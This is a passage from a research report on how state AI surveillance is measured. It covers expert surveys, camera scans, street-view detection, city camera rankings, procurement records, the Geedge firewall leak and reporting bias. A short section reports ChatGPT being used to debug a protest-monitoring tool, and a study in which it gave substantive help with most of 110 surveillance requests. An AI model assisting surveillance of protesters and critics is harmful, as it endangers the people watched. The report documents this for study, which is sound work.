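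A more basic problem is that the two groups of experts may have read the same material. Freedom House's country reports are public, and a coder unsure about a question may well consult them. Both groups also follow the same newspapers and campaign organisations. Suppose half the variation in each score comes from the real level of repression, 35 percent from misleading reports that both groups have read, and 15 percent from each group's separate errors. The two scores would then have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, but each would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the real level of repression.

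The survey's statistical model assumes that each coder's errors are independent of the others', so it produces a narrow interval when five coders agree. If they agree because they all read the same article, the model treats their shared error as part of the true level. The published interval therefore measures how much the coders disagree, and it can be narrow even when all of them are wrong.

### Local knowledge and reputation

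Experts are most useful where documents are misleading or do not exist. For example, a Thai specialist told Feldstein that Phuket's smart city had only free Wi-Fi, correcting an error that a search of news reports would have repeated. An expert who lives in the country may also hear from released detainees which of their messages the police had read, or know that a command centre has been empty since its opening ceremony.

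Experts can also recognise surveillance that a dataset of AI sales would not include because it involves no product to count. Vesteinsson describes a July 2025 decree that required every internet provider in Kyrgyzstan to send its international traffic through ElKat, a company the state had just taken over. This made it much easier for the authorities to watch what people do online.

Where government secrecy keeps surveillance out of the press, even coders who live in the country may know little more about it than anyone else, but they still have to choose an answer. They will naturally reason from the government's reputation. A coder who knows that a regime jails its critics will probably assume that it also reads their posts, and will often be right.

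The survey's scores can mislead researchers who study which governments monitor their citizens. If coders partly infer monitoring from regime type, autocracies will score worse even if they monitor no more than democracies do, and the researchers' results will reflect the coders' assumption. Coders may also score a government more harshly after a leak about its spying, even if its practices haven't changed. Carter and Carter faced this problem when they used the scores to estimate the effects of Huawei's projects.

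Anchoring vignettes show how strictly a coder rates an invented country, but they can't correct a mistaken belief based on a real country's reputation. Adding coders doesn't help either if they all share that belief.

A better check would use evidence that the coders could not have seen when they answered. For example, leaked contracts might later show which of 20 governments had bought monitoring software. If the buyers had scored worse before the leak than other governments of the same regime type, the coders probably knew something beyond reputation. Network tests already offer an independent check on website blocking and internet shutdowns, but they can detect little when a government silently reads public posts.

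## Technical measurement: network scans, camera counts and traces of AI use

Technical measurement means observing a surveillance system, or traces of it, directly instead of collecting reports about it. Researchers can contact addresses across the internet and record which devices respond, look for cameras in street photographs, or test government documents for signs that a language model wrote them. The results don't depend on a company's publicity or a coder's opinion of a government, so researchers can use them to check the other datasets. But these methods usually provide only indirect evidence of state AI surveillance, since a street photograph, for example, can show a camera but not the software analysing its pictures.

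### Scanning the internet for cameras

A scanner tries to connect to internet addresses on the ports, or numbered channels, that cameras and video recorders commonly use. The reply often identifies the manufacturer, for instance in the title of a login page. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys run these scans continually, so researchers can query the results without scanning themselves. According to *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026), such data include open ports, the services running on them and some descriptive details, but not a device's internal configuration.

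Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, published one of the widest counts in *Global Locations of Hikvision & Dahua Surveillance Cameras*. It searched Shodan throughout September 2021 and found 6.3 million camera networks outside China, 4.8 million with Hikvision equipment and 1.5 million with Dahua's. The networks were in 191 countries, with 13 percent in Vietnam and 11 percent in the United States. Feldstein's 2019 index had listed Hikvision in only 15 countries, so the scan strongly supports IPVM's complaint that the index missed most of the company's reach.

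Each network is a single internet address, which may have one camera behind it or dozens, so Top10VPN expects the number of cameras to be many times higher than 6.3 million. However, that figure may overstate the number of networks. Top10VPN describes its totals as unique addresses, but according to its methodology, it counts combinations of address and port, so a recorder reachable on three ports could be counted three times.

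For a study of state surveillance, identifying who owns a camera is a bigger problem. An IP address reveals an internet provider and an approximate location, but a police station may use the same provider as the bakery next door. Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, ran a scan in May 2026 and found that camera feeds viewable without a password were overwhelmingly on home and mobile connections. A police force that secures its network properly keeps its cameras off the open internet, so a scan will tend to miss the cameras such a study needs to count.

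Scans are also a poor guide to change over time. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019) reports more than a million exposed cameras, including at least 260,415 Hikvision devices. In 2021, Top10VPN found 4.8 million Hikvision networks outside China alone. In 2026, Mysterium VPN found just over three million devices from Hikvision and Dahua combined. It is much more likely that the searches differed than that Hikvision's presence grew eighteenfold and the two companies then lost about half their customers. Top10VPN could not compare its 2021 data with its 2020 data because Shodan had changed how it scanned.

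Brand names also complicate the counts because other companies resell the same hardware under their own labels. For Comparitech's *Which places have the most Hikvision & Dahua camera networks?*, researchers had to search for 17 additional brands. Totals would also fall if owners responded to attacks by taking their cameras off the open internet, even if the cameras kept recording. Censys' *Hunting Cameras in the Dark* cites a rise in attacks on internet-connected cameras after the conflict in Iran began.

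Finding servers could tell researchers more than finding cameras. The 2019 scan also found over 125,000 exposed surveillance servers, though many were products for handling ordinary CCTV video. A login page for a facial recognition platform, at an address registered to a police force, would be good evidence that the force had installed the platform, though it wouldn't show whether anyone had loaded a watchlist.

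### Finding cameras in street photographs

Street photographs show cameras that have no internet connection. In 2021, Sheng, Yao and Goel trained a computer vision model to find surveillance cameras in Google Street View images. They applied it to 1.6 million images from ten large American cities and six major cities elsewhere, and people checked every detection. Their estimates ranged from 0.2 cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.9 in Seoul.

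The human check removes false positives, but the model also misses cameras. The researchers corrected for this using its recall, which is the share of visible cameras that it finds. In simplified form, the calculation is:

cameras per km = confirmed cameras ÷ (recall × km of road covered by the images)

To estimate recall, the researchers ran the camera-detection model on photographs in which they already knew where the cameras were, and it found 63 percent of them. Suppose people confirm 63 of the model's detections in images covering 200 kilometres of road. Dividing 63 by 0.63 gives an estimate of about 100 visible cameras, or 0.5 per kilometre.

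Few other counts of surveillance include a measured detection rate, so this is an advantage. However, the accuracy of the correction depends on the test photographs, many of which showed cameras in San Francisco. If the model found only half the cameras in another city, the same 63 detections would imply 126 cameras instead of 100. The correction also doesn't account for cameras that can't be seen from the road.

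*Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities* (Dahir, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used the method to compare neighbourhoods. It analysed 100,000 images per city from 2015 and found that cameras were most common in racially diverse areas. It also compared older images (median year 2007) with newer ones from around 2019, and found that cameras had increased most where white residents moved into largely non-white neighbourhoods.

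With a recall of 0.63, the true number of cameras would be about 59 percent higher than the number detected, a larger gap than Dahir and colleagues suggest when they say they may be "slightly underestimating" it. The undercount matters less for comparing neighbourhoods, provided the model misses cameras at a similar rate everywhere. Comparing years is riskier, because sharper images in 2019 would reveal cameras that were already there in 2007 but went undetected.

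Newer training data may improve the detectors. *Surveillance camera image dataset for visual classification in criminal investigation research* provides 1,421 labelled pictures of cameras, and one model trained on them classified 98.1 percent of test images correctly. But the model only had to detect whether a picture contained a camera, and cameras are rare in street scenes. If 1 percent of 100,000 street images showed a camera and the model wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the rest, it would produce nearly 1,900 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct detections, so people would still have to check the results.

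Extending the method worldwide would also require suitable photographs. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) maps the over- and undersampled parts of each city by comparing where street-view images come from with where they would come from if vehicles drove every road equally often. Researchers could use such maps to adjust for uneven coverage, but not to fill in places with no images, and Google has very little street-level imagery of mainland China.

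### What runs behind the camera

Even a perfect camera count would not measure AI surveillance, because software can analyse footage in the camera, on a recorder, in a command centre or in a distant data centre, even months after recording. The camera may look the same in every case, as in Hong Kong before and after police activated facial recognition. Dahir and colleagues could not determine who owned the cameras they found, whether the cameras worked or who watched the footage.

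A camera's model is also becoming a weaker guide to what the camera can do. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, let an operator search video by describing what to look for, so an old camera can become part of an AI system without any change to the camera itself. These AI models are not yet reliable. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union cites an IPVM test in which one such product gave some "incredibly impressive" results and others that were "incredibly bad".

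### Rankings of cameras per head

Newspapers most often quote camera figures from rankings of the world's "most surveilled" cities. The numbers in these rankings mostly come from other people's reports, although they resemble technical measurements. Comparitech, a technology review website, takes its figures for 150 cities from government reports, police websites and news articles.

Comparitech derives its figures for Chinese cities from a national estimate. It divides an estimated 700 million cameras by China's population and applies the resulting rate, 494.25 cameras per 1,000 people, to every Chinese city. Shanghai's 15,065,778 cameras are therefore its population multiplied by the national rate. The 700 million figure is also doubtful. It is part of an industry estimate of a billion surveillance cameras worldwide, which presumably includes those in shops and offices, yet Comparitech assigns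 all 700 million to a single state project.

The 2019 edition, as reported by Security Magazine, listed 800,000 cameras in Beijing and a rate less than a quarter of Chongqing's. The current edition lists 11.2 million cameras in Beijing and identical rates for the two cities. Most of that change must come from the new method.

London went the other way. It had 627,707 cameras in the 2019 edition and has just over 130,000 in the current one, which concentrates on public cameras. The older figure probably included many private ones. A scan produces a third number, as Comparitech's *Which of the top 50 UK cities have the most Hikvision* shows:

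| Source | What it counts | London |
|---|---|---|
| Comparitech ranking, 2019 | Security cameras, probably including private ones | 627,707 |
| Comparitech ranking, current | Mainly public cameras | Over 130,000 |
| Comparitech scan | Hikvision and Dahua networks visible online | 91,317 |

The scan page also converts its total into "cameras per square mile", although the scan counted networks. None of the three figures estimates the number of cameras with AI.

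Private cameras distort the current ranking as well. Lahore is in the top ten with 410,297 cameras, but 400,000 of these are private cameras whose locations police have mapped. Without them, the city's rate would drop from 27.7 cameras per 1,000 people to 0.7. Police can use the map to see where to request footage, but it doesn't give them a live feed. The Los Angeles County sheriff's office separately records over 1,700 registered cameras and 2,900 that it can watch directly.

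Comparitech acknowledges many of these weaknesses and uses the lower number when two sources disagree. It also lowered Delhi's total after learning that earlier editions had counted some proposed cameras that were never installed. Rankings also depend on the measure used: Surfshark, using data from November 2020, put Chennai first for camera density and Beijing first for the number of cameras. Such rankings can suggest where to look for a city's official figures, but they are too inconsistent to compare countries or measure growth.

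### Patents and papers as a measure of supply

Researchers who cannot inspect the software behind a camera can still study where such software comes from. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) collected more than 19,000 papers published at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and over 23,000 patents that cite them. They labelled a patent as surveillance-related if it contained any word from a list of indicators.

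Of the papers cited in any patent, surveillance patents cited 50 percent of those from the 1990s and 79 percent of those from the 2010s. Between the two decades, the number of papers cited in any patent rose from 664 to 2,327. The number cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, accounting for about nine tenths of that increase, while the number cited only in other patents stayed relatively stable.

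Kalluri and colleagues also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to Nature Asia (2025), which summarises the version later published in *Nature*, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents involved extracting data about humans. This category is much wider than state surveillance, since software that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian also has to detect a human body.

The word list can wrongly include a patent that mentions security as one of a dozen possible uses, and miss one that avoids the subject by calling people "objects", a habit that Kalluri and colleagues found to be widespread. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that publication counts also omit classified work and unpublished industry research. CSET still considers the counts useful for tracking a field's growth and the interests of a country's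 researchers.

Data on patents and research papers measure the supply of surveillance technology. They might help identify countries able to build their own systems, which a dataset of international sales would miss. They can't identify which governments use the technology, because a government can buy facial recognition even if no local researcher has published on it, and companies patent many inventions that nobody ever sells.

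### How remote tests compare with experts

Internet censorship is easier to test from outside than surveillance, and several organisations have recorded it. In 2023, two researchers who had worked at the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, compared four of the resulting datasets. The datasets from Freedom House and V-Dem contain expert judgements. Those from the OpenNet Initiative and the campaign group Access Now rely on software tests or user reports of particular incidents, which people then check. The researchers call this remote measurement.

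The researchers reduced every score to a yes or no for each country and year. For 2016 to 2020, they had 325 cases covered by Freedom House, V-Dem and Access Now:

| | Internet shutdowns | Social media blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 64% | 58% |
| Only V-Dem records one | 19% | 14% |
| Only Access Now records one | 1% | 1% |
| Only Access Now fails to record one | 9% | 17% |

They concluded that experts tend to report censorship that did not happen, while remote measurement tends to miss censorship that did. Some cases support this. V-Dem recorded a shutdown in Venezuela in 2019, although the government had apparently blocked only social media. That same year, Access Now missed a social media block in Kazakhstan that other sources confirm.

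There was no independent record to check the datasets against, so when only one reported censorship, it could be wrong or it could have found something the other missed. Converting the answers to yes or no also made V-Dem appear more prone to report censorship, because any average answer other than "never or almost never" counted as a yes. When the researchers also counted "rarely" as a no, agreement between the datasets rose by 6 to 14 percent. V-Dem still had more unmatched reports of censorship than the remote data in three of the four comparisons.

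The shutdowns that Access Now missed were concentrated in closed countries. Of the 30 that both expert sources recorded and Access Now did not, 20 were in North Africa, the Middle East or Central Asia. Access Now relies on local volunteers, internet companies and journalists to confirm an incident, and they have the least freedom to do so in closed countries. A remote dataset can therefore have the same gaps as a search of the press.

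The trade-off between false positives and missed cases probably applies to surveillance too, but the main strength of remote measurement, direct testing, carries over less well. A user or a program can observe censorship by trying to load a blocked website. When an agency reads a public post or matches a face, the person it is watching usually notices nothing, and there is no equivalent test.

### Language models in government documents

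Some uses of AI leave traces in what a government publishes. For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a pilot study from July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 public documents from six Chinese and four American sources. They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates the fraction of a text written by a language model. As a baseline, they used documents from 2021, before such models were in wide use.

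The 2021 scores were near zero for every source. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The average flagged fraction was 7 percent for the Chinese sources (plausible range 2 to 12 percent) and 5 percent for the American ones (1 to 11 percent), so the ranges overlap almost completely. China's internet regulator had one of the highest scores, at 13 percent. Among the American sources, the army journal *Military Review* scored highest, at 10 percent. The White House science office showed no signal, but that result rests on only five documents from 2026.

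Detectors can fail when someone edits or disguises the text. They may also perform differently in Chinese and English, and Pangram has had little independent testing in Chinese. Pangram helped fund the study, which is a reason to repeat it with another detector. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose using the scores to choose which agencies to investigate further, and do not treat them as proof about any single document.

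The pilot is even weaker evidence of surveillance. An agency's score rises when a press officer drafts an announcement with a chatbot, which involves no monitoring. A security service that uses a language model to analyse thousands of intercepted messages may publish nothing. The pilot is better evidence that officials have access to language models and are comfortable using them than that they use them to watch people.

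### The blind spot created by general-purpose models

Most methods for finding AI surveillance rely on evidence of a surveillance product, such as a facial recognition contract or a safe city platform. An agency that uses a general-purpose language model may have no such product. Its staff can ask the model to summarise a dissident's posts or sort complaints by political attitude, and the model may appear in the accounts as office software.

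AI companies sometimes catch people misusing their models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI announced it had banned accounts it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights protests, and had written sales pitches for it. According to those pitches, the findings went to Chinese authorities. This is good evidence that someone was developing the tool, but a sales pitch is weak evidence that an agency was using it.

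Such reports cover only what a provider detects on its own service and decides to publish. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar users it missed. An agency can also download a model and run it on its own computers, where the developer cannot see its requests. Counts of provider reports by country would therefore reflect the providers' investigations more than which governments monitor people this way.

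A case study by Hussain and Vincent of Simon Fraser University tested whether ordinary access to a chatbot is enough to get help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, they put 110 surveillance-related requests to the public version of ChatGPT and received substantive help with about two thirds. They designed the requests to explore what the chatbot could produce, so this figure does not estimate how often it would help in general. The figure also does not show that any government has used ChatGPT in this way.

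Nearly every government can now obtain a general-purpose AI model, so knowing that a government has a surveillance capability is less informative than it used to be. Governments differ instead in whom they analyse and what they do with the results. The best evidence of this would be an agency's own logs and internal instructions, which outsiders see only if someone discloses or leaks them.

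## Procurement records, leaked files and field investigations

Outsiders sometimes obtain an agency's own documents through a published tender, a leak, a court case or a freedom of information request. These records cover far fewer countries than an index or an expert survey, but they describe individual systems in much more detail.

Each kind of record tends to capture a different stage of a project. In Sorvana, the invented port city, the 2021 contract would give the buyer, price and specification. A leaked support ticket from 2023 would show that the recognition software could not connect to the identity register. A visitor to the command centre in 2024 would find officers watching the screens themselves. Only a 2026 court file, from a case brought by one of the strike organisers, would show who the police were looking for.

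### Tenders, contracts and shipping records

China is a closed state, but its police forces buy much of their equipment through public tenders. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the four economists who later built the dataset of surveillance AI sales, uses nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It compares the timing of local police purchases from facial recognition companies with that of 9,267 incidents of unrest. Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. Where they had bought more, weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest than elsewhere.

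The economists could match purchases with unrest much more closely in time using the contracts than using their export data, which allowed matching only by year. But the unrest data again came from GDELT, so press attention could have distorted them in the same way. A contract also shows only what a police force ordered, and the drop in unrest is indirect evidence that officers used the software.

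Contracts can also show what surveillance costs. A study reported in *Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia collectively spend over $1 billion* puts the five countries' combined spending on digital surveillance at more than $1 billion a year. That figure covers digital surveillance in general, not AI specifically. Prices and specifications alone don't show how governments use the technology, but the researchers also found that governments had used it to spy on opposition politicians, journalists and peaceful activists, and had singled some of them out for arrest and even torture.

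When a government keeps its contracts secret, trade records may show what equipment it has imported. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes an investigation that used subscription databases of international trade to find that the Canadian company Sandvine had appeared in Pakistani trade data as early as 2017 and had shipped equipment to at least three companies with a history of government work. Sandvine supplied the first version of Pakistan's national firewall, installed in 2018.

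Using the same databases, Amnesty International identified a German company, Utimaco, and an Emirati one, Datafusion, as the main suppliers of a separate system for intercepting calls and messages. Amnesty International's technologist says this system lets the government spy on more than four million people at any given time. That figure measures capacity, since interception begins only when an operator enters a phone number. A shipment is also weaker evidence than a contract, because the company that receives it may have several customers.

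Even a contract can omit the supplier's name. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, cites a 2023 draft contract for the sale of a "secure web gateway" to Myanmar's communications ministry that does not name the Chinese supplier. However, leaked correspondence between the ministry and Geedge Networks concerns a "secure web gateway system project", so Geedge was very probably the seller.

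### The Geedge leak of September 2025

Geedge is a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet. Geedge sells a commercial version of the firewall, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which governments install at internet providers.

On 11 September 2025, the hacktivist collective Enlace Hacktivista published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge and MESA, a related research lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents. About four fifths of the data is a repository of Linux software packages. The internal documentation (14 gibibytes) and the records from the system Geedge's staff used to track technical problems (2.6 gibibytes) reveal the most about customers.

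A group of journalists and campaigners had already spent almost a year studying the files. The group included Amnesty International, Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project and four news organisations. InterSecLab, a digital forensics laboratory, made the files searchable and did much of the technical analysis.

Geedge did not answer detailed questions about the findings, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall* (2025), but there is good evidence that the files are genuine. They indicate that Geedge used licensing software from the French company Thales, which confirmed that Geedge was a client but said its software had nothing to do with surveillance (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy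 of the firewall from the leaked code, and that much working software would be extremely hard to forge.

The leaked Geedge files identify four foreign customers. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) names Kazakhstan as the first. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after the Tigray war broke out, and in Pakistan in 2023, after Sandvine pulled out. Global Voices also gives 2023 as the date for Myanmar, but Justice For Myanmar found documents describing a pilot there between June and November 2022. Slides presented at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, mention an unidentified fifth foreign customer. Geedge also worked in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu.

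The files are most detailed on Myanmar. At each internet provider, equipment taps the optical fibres and passes the traffic to Geedge's machines, which inspect, filter and log it. Servers analyse the records. Officials at two command centres, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw, can access the results and set nationwide blocking rules. The system can also locate a mobile phone user in real time from the cell the phone is connected to.

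Six telecoms companies had joined by 2022 and at least 13 by 2024, with equipment in 26 data centres. Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging app Signal. Together, the networks serve 33.4 million internet users. Tom's Hardware's *China's Great Firewall springs huge leak* reports that the system's dashboards monitored 81 million simultaneous connections. One phone can open many connections at once, so this figure is not a count of people.

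Most of this is filtering and interception, which don't require machine learning. The nearest thing to AI surveillance is Cyber Narrator, a program Geedge tested in Xinjiang to analyse people's online behaviour and map their relationships. Geedge also worked there on detecting unusual gatherings from people's locations. Myanmar's package included Cyber Narrator too, but the documents describe it there as a tool for finding the addresses of proxies that evade the firewall. A researcher who saw only the product's name on an invoice could easily assume that Myanmar had everything Geedge tried in Xinjiang.

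Leaks can also show whether a system is running. In April 2024, the Myanmar operator Mytel had network disruptions linked to the gateway, and its technicians made a flawed attempt to fix them. Another provider, Frontiir, denies having Geedge hardware. Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab say the denial is false, and the files contain a diagram of Geedge's equipment in Frontiir's Yangon data centre.

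The leak contains less information about what governments chose to block, because Geedge treated customers' blocking lists as confidential and few are in the files. Sheffey and colleagues therefore extracted 6.9 million web domains from the data and tested them from inside several countries. They found 113,796 of the domains blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. These tests show that the sites are blocked, but not whether Geedge's equipment blocks them.

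The researchers could not test from Ethiopia or Kazakhstan. But the two files containing the most censored domains are marked with Geedge's code for Ethiopia, and the researchers think the lists in them came from taps on network traffic. If so, Ethiopians' browsing data reached a laboratory in China, a transfer that no tender would have revealed. InterSecLab separately found that Geedge shared data on its clients' internet users with students at MESA.

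The leak may help researchers find customers who are not named in it. Ablove and colleagues identified quirks in how the firewall generates random numbers and reads traffic that can reveal its use. A scan for these quirks could become one of the few technical tests that identify a specific product rather than a generic camera or server.

### Testing the indices against the leak

The four customers named in these files provide a small test of the other datasets, because neither Feldstein nor the expert coders had the files when they compiled their data.

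| Country | Geedge's work began | In the 2019 AIGS Index | *Freedom on the Net 2024* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Around 2019 | Yes | Not Free |
| Ethiopia | Around 2021 | No | Not Free |
| Myanmar | 2022 | Yes | Not Free, tied with China for the lowest score |
| Pakistan | 2023 | Yes | Not Free |

Feldstein's 2019 table includes three of the four countries, all but Ethiopia. Those three should still be on the 2022 list, and Feldstein may have added Ethiopia by then.

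Three matches out of four are weak evidence that the index is accurate. The 2019 edition listed 43 percent of all countries, so someone who picked four at random would find three or more of them on the list about one time in five. The index also excludes filtering, so Pakistan can be on it for its cameras and Ethiopia can be rightly absent despite its firewall. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Feldstein's search finds hidden AI surveillance.

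The expert scores are a closer match for the leak because they cover website blocking. They include Freedom House's ratings and Feldstein's Digital Repression Index, which gave Pakistan 0.65 for 2021, the sixth-worst score among the 67 "swing states" in his 2022 essay. The other three customers were not in that group. Colombia had the group's worst score, 1.09, although V-Dem classed it as an electoral democracy and it does not appear among Geedge's known customers.

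But the experts had an easy task. Pakistan's earlier firewall had been in the news since 2019, and any informed person would have expected heavy censorship from Myanmar's junta. A harder test would be whether the experts noticed the new equipment. A worse score for social media monitoring in Myanmar after the 2022 pilot would be some evidence that they did, though the score might have worsened anyway after the 2021 coup.

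All four governments were also customers of one company, Geedge. The leak cannot show how many countries the indices list wrongly, because a country that never bought from Geedge may have bought from another supplier. The fifth customer is unidentified, so it cannot be checked against the indices.

### Court cases and information requests

Court cases can provide evidence, often missing from contracts, that police actually used a system. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police traced him within days. Russian law did not require them to record their use of facial recognition, but the government did not deny using it and offered no other explanation for how police found him so quickly. The court concluded that police had used it and had violated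 his rights.

Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* (2025) describes the growing use of unlawfully collected surveillance data against protesters in court. Such cases may be the best public evidence that a government has used a surveillance system against its critics, but they are a poor basis for comparing countries. A prosecutor can leave facial recognition out of the case file if an officer later identifies the suspect by eye, and people whom the police watch but never charge do not appear in court records.

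Information requests tend to reveal plans and purposes. Privacy International's *When Spiders Share Webs* examines a West African police database that the European Union funds and the police organisation INTERPOL runs. Documents disclosed to Privacy International revealed that one aim of the programme was to curb free movement within West Africa. The disclosure is valuable because officials seldom state such an aim in press releases, but it does not show how often police search the database.

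The method also depends on governments answering requests for information. Eduardo Ferreyra, the Argentine campaigner, told Feldstein that requests about surveillance technology face delays or go unanswered. When governments do answer, they can provide details missing from a tender, such as how many cameras use a watchlist.

### Systems that failed or stood idle

Visiting a site is the most direct way to find out whether a system works, but access is difficult. Anyone can see a camera on a pole, and in Belgrade campaigners from the SHARE Foundation put stickers on the poles to draw attention to Huawei's cameras. To learn whether facial recognition is running, however, a researcher usually has to enter the command centre or talk to someone who works there.

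Vendors routinely get this access. During the 2022 trial in Myanmar, Geedge's technicians inspected server rooms, trained staff and demonstrated how to block VPNs and limit YouTube. Their notes are close to what an independent inspector would want, but outsiders can read them only because they were leaked.

Interviews are often the next best source, and they have revealed many disappointing projects. Feldstein attributes the failures to a lack of capacity or expertise, or to equipment that cannot exchange data. One smart city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years of legal and logistical problems. In the Philippines, pressure from campaigners and members of parliament caused long delays in funding the 12,000-camera project with Huawei.

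Lahore's Safe City is a less clear case. Feldstein lists it among the disappointments because crime did not fall, but the 8,000 cameras could have been working, and police could have used them every day, without reducing crime. The crime figures also cover all of Punjab, which has roughly ten times Lahore's population, so a change in the city might not show up in them. On this evidence, Lahore should stay in a count of working systems.

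Failed systems inflate a count of countries using AI surveillance only when a listed country has no working system. Kenya would remain in the AIGS Index without its stalled smart city because Nairobi has a separate Huawei network. If, for illustration, 15 of the 97 countries in the 2022 edition had only idle systems, the number using AI surveillance would be 82, or 46 percent of the countries examined instead of 54 percent.

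Removing only the documented failures would lower the count in relatively open countries and leave it unchanged in closed ones. Researchers hear about failures mainly where officials, campaigners and journalists can talk, as in Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. An empty command centre in Turkmenistan would probably go unnoticed and stay in the count.

An idle system can also resume operation. A compiler who had deleted Sorvana in 2024 would have been wrong a year later. Compilers would do better to keep such projects in the dataset and record their status and the date it was last checked.

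### Privacy International's global report

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, published its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* in October 2026. The report collects cases of abuse instead of counting systems. The cases involve technology that governments use to suppress dissent or control whole groups of people, in democracies as well as autocracies. It has chapters on facial recognition, mobile phone extraction, spyware, social media monitoring and mass interception of communications. Of these, Feldstein counts only facial recognition and social media monitoring.

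The countries covered vary by technology. The facial recognition case studies cover Brazil, the UK, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and there is also a section on protests. The spyware chapter covers a much wider range of countries, including Poland, Greece, Mexico, Sudan and the Gulf states. The chapter on phone extraction groups its examples by target: activists, journalists and migrants. EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, a summary by Privacy International for a network of European digital rights groups, adds that the social media cases include screening applicants for American student visas and monitoring protesters in Colombia, the UK and Mexico.

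These cases are illustrative, not a representative sample. The facial recognition chapter gives about six pages to the UK, two to Brazil, and one to Israel and the occupied territories. The UK probably gets more space because the group has followed British policing for years and British police disclose a fair amount, rather than because abuse is that much worse there. None of Geedge's four known foreign customers has its own section in the chapters on facial recognition or spyware.

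The report's cases show that abuse occurs in very different political systems, which a table of installed equipment cannot show. Privacy International says the report conveys "a wider emerging trend", but to establish a trend, the group would need to repeat the same search every year and report the countries where it found nothing.

The cases would be more useful to other researchers as a check on existing datasets. For each documented use of facial recognition against protesters, they could see whether the AIGS Index already listed the country and whether the expert scores had changed. Cases reflected in neither would be the most informative.

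### Intelligence agencies

Even this range of sources barely covers intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, tries to establish how these agencies use AI, with a focus on the UK. The researchers had to rely on leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests, policy papers and public statements.

They conclude, with suitable caution, that agencies "appear" to use AI to sift huge quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. Spending is the best documented part. In 2025, the British government allocated an extra £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology for national security. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that Amazon's cloud division had won a contract to host data for British intelligence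 agencies. Such spending shows that the agencies are building capacity, but a hosting contract would reveal little about whether the data are payroll records or intercepted messages.

In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. Such statements cannot replace records, because the chiefs chose what to reveal and had reasons both to impress rivals and to conceal specific methods.

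The law does little to fill the gap, because Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules that apply to other public bodies. Privacy International suspects that most other countries' agencies also use AI with few safeguards. This is plausible, but research on one unusually well-studied country is weak evidence for it.

This secrecy does not affect Britain's entry in a dataset that records only whether a country uses AI surveillance, because any such dataset would list Britain for its police cameras. But in a country whose police have no such cameras, an intelligence agency could monitor the whole population and the dataset would still record no AI surveillance.

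## Reporting bias: what the counts miss and how far they can be corrected

Nearly every dataset of AI surveillance relies on published information, so a system in Denmark is probably more likely to be counted than the same system in Turkmenistan. This can distort comparisons between countries.

### From the recorded share to the true share

For any group of countries:

recorded share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

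The first part covers countries that have a system and appear in the dataset. The second covers countries that have no system but appear anyway, so the false positive rate here is the share of countries without a system that the dataset wrongly lists. Anyone who knew both error rates could work backwards:

true share = (recorded share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

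In 2019, Feldstein recorded AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies, with 41 percent in each of the two classes between them. He concluded that liberal democracies are "major users". But very different worlds could have produced the same two figures, even with no false positives at all. All the detection rates below are assumed:

| Assumption | Detection rate, advanced democracies | Detection rate, closed autocracies | True share, advanced democracies | True share, closed autocracies |
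|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal detection | 80% | 80% | 64% | 46% |
| Equal adoption | 64% | 46% | 80% | 80% |
| Much weaker detection in autocracies | 75% | 40% | 68% | 93% |

The true share of 80 percent in the middle row is also an assumption, since nobody has measured it. In that row, a difference of 18 points in detection is enough to create the whole gap. In the last row, closed autocracies are well ahead.

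Since a true share cannot exceed 100 percent, the recorded shares imply detection rates of at least 51 and 37 percent if there are no false positives. False positives change the estimates little when many countries have systems. A false positive rate of 5 percent would lower both implied true shares in the middle row from 80 to 78 percent. False positives matter more for a rare technology. If only 10 percent of countries had it, a dataset with 50 percent detection and 5 percent false positives would record 9.5 percent, close to the true share, but nearly half of its entries would be wrong.

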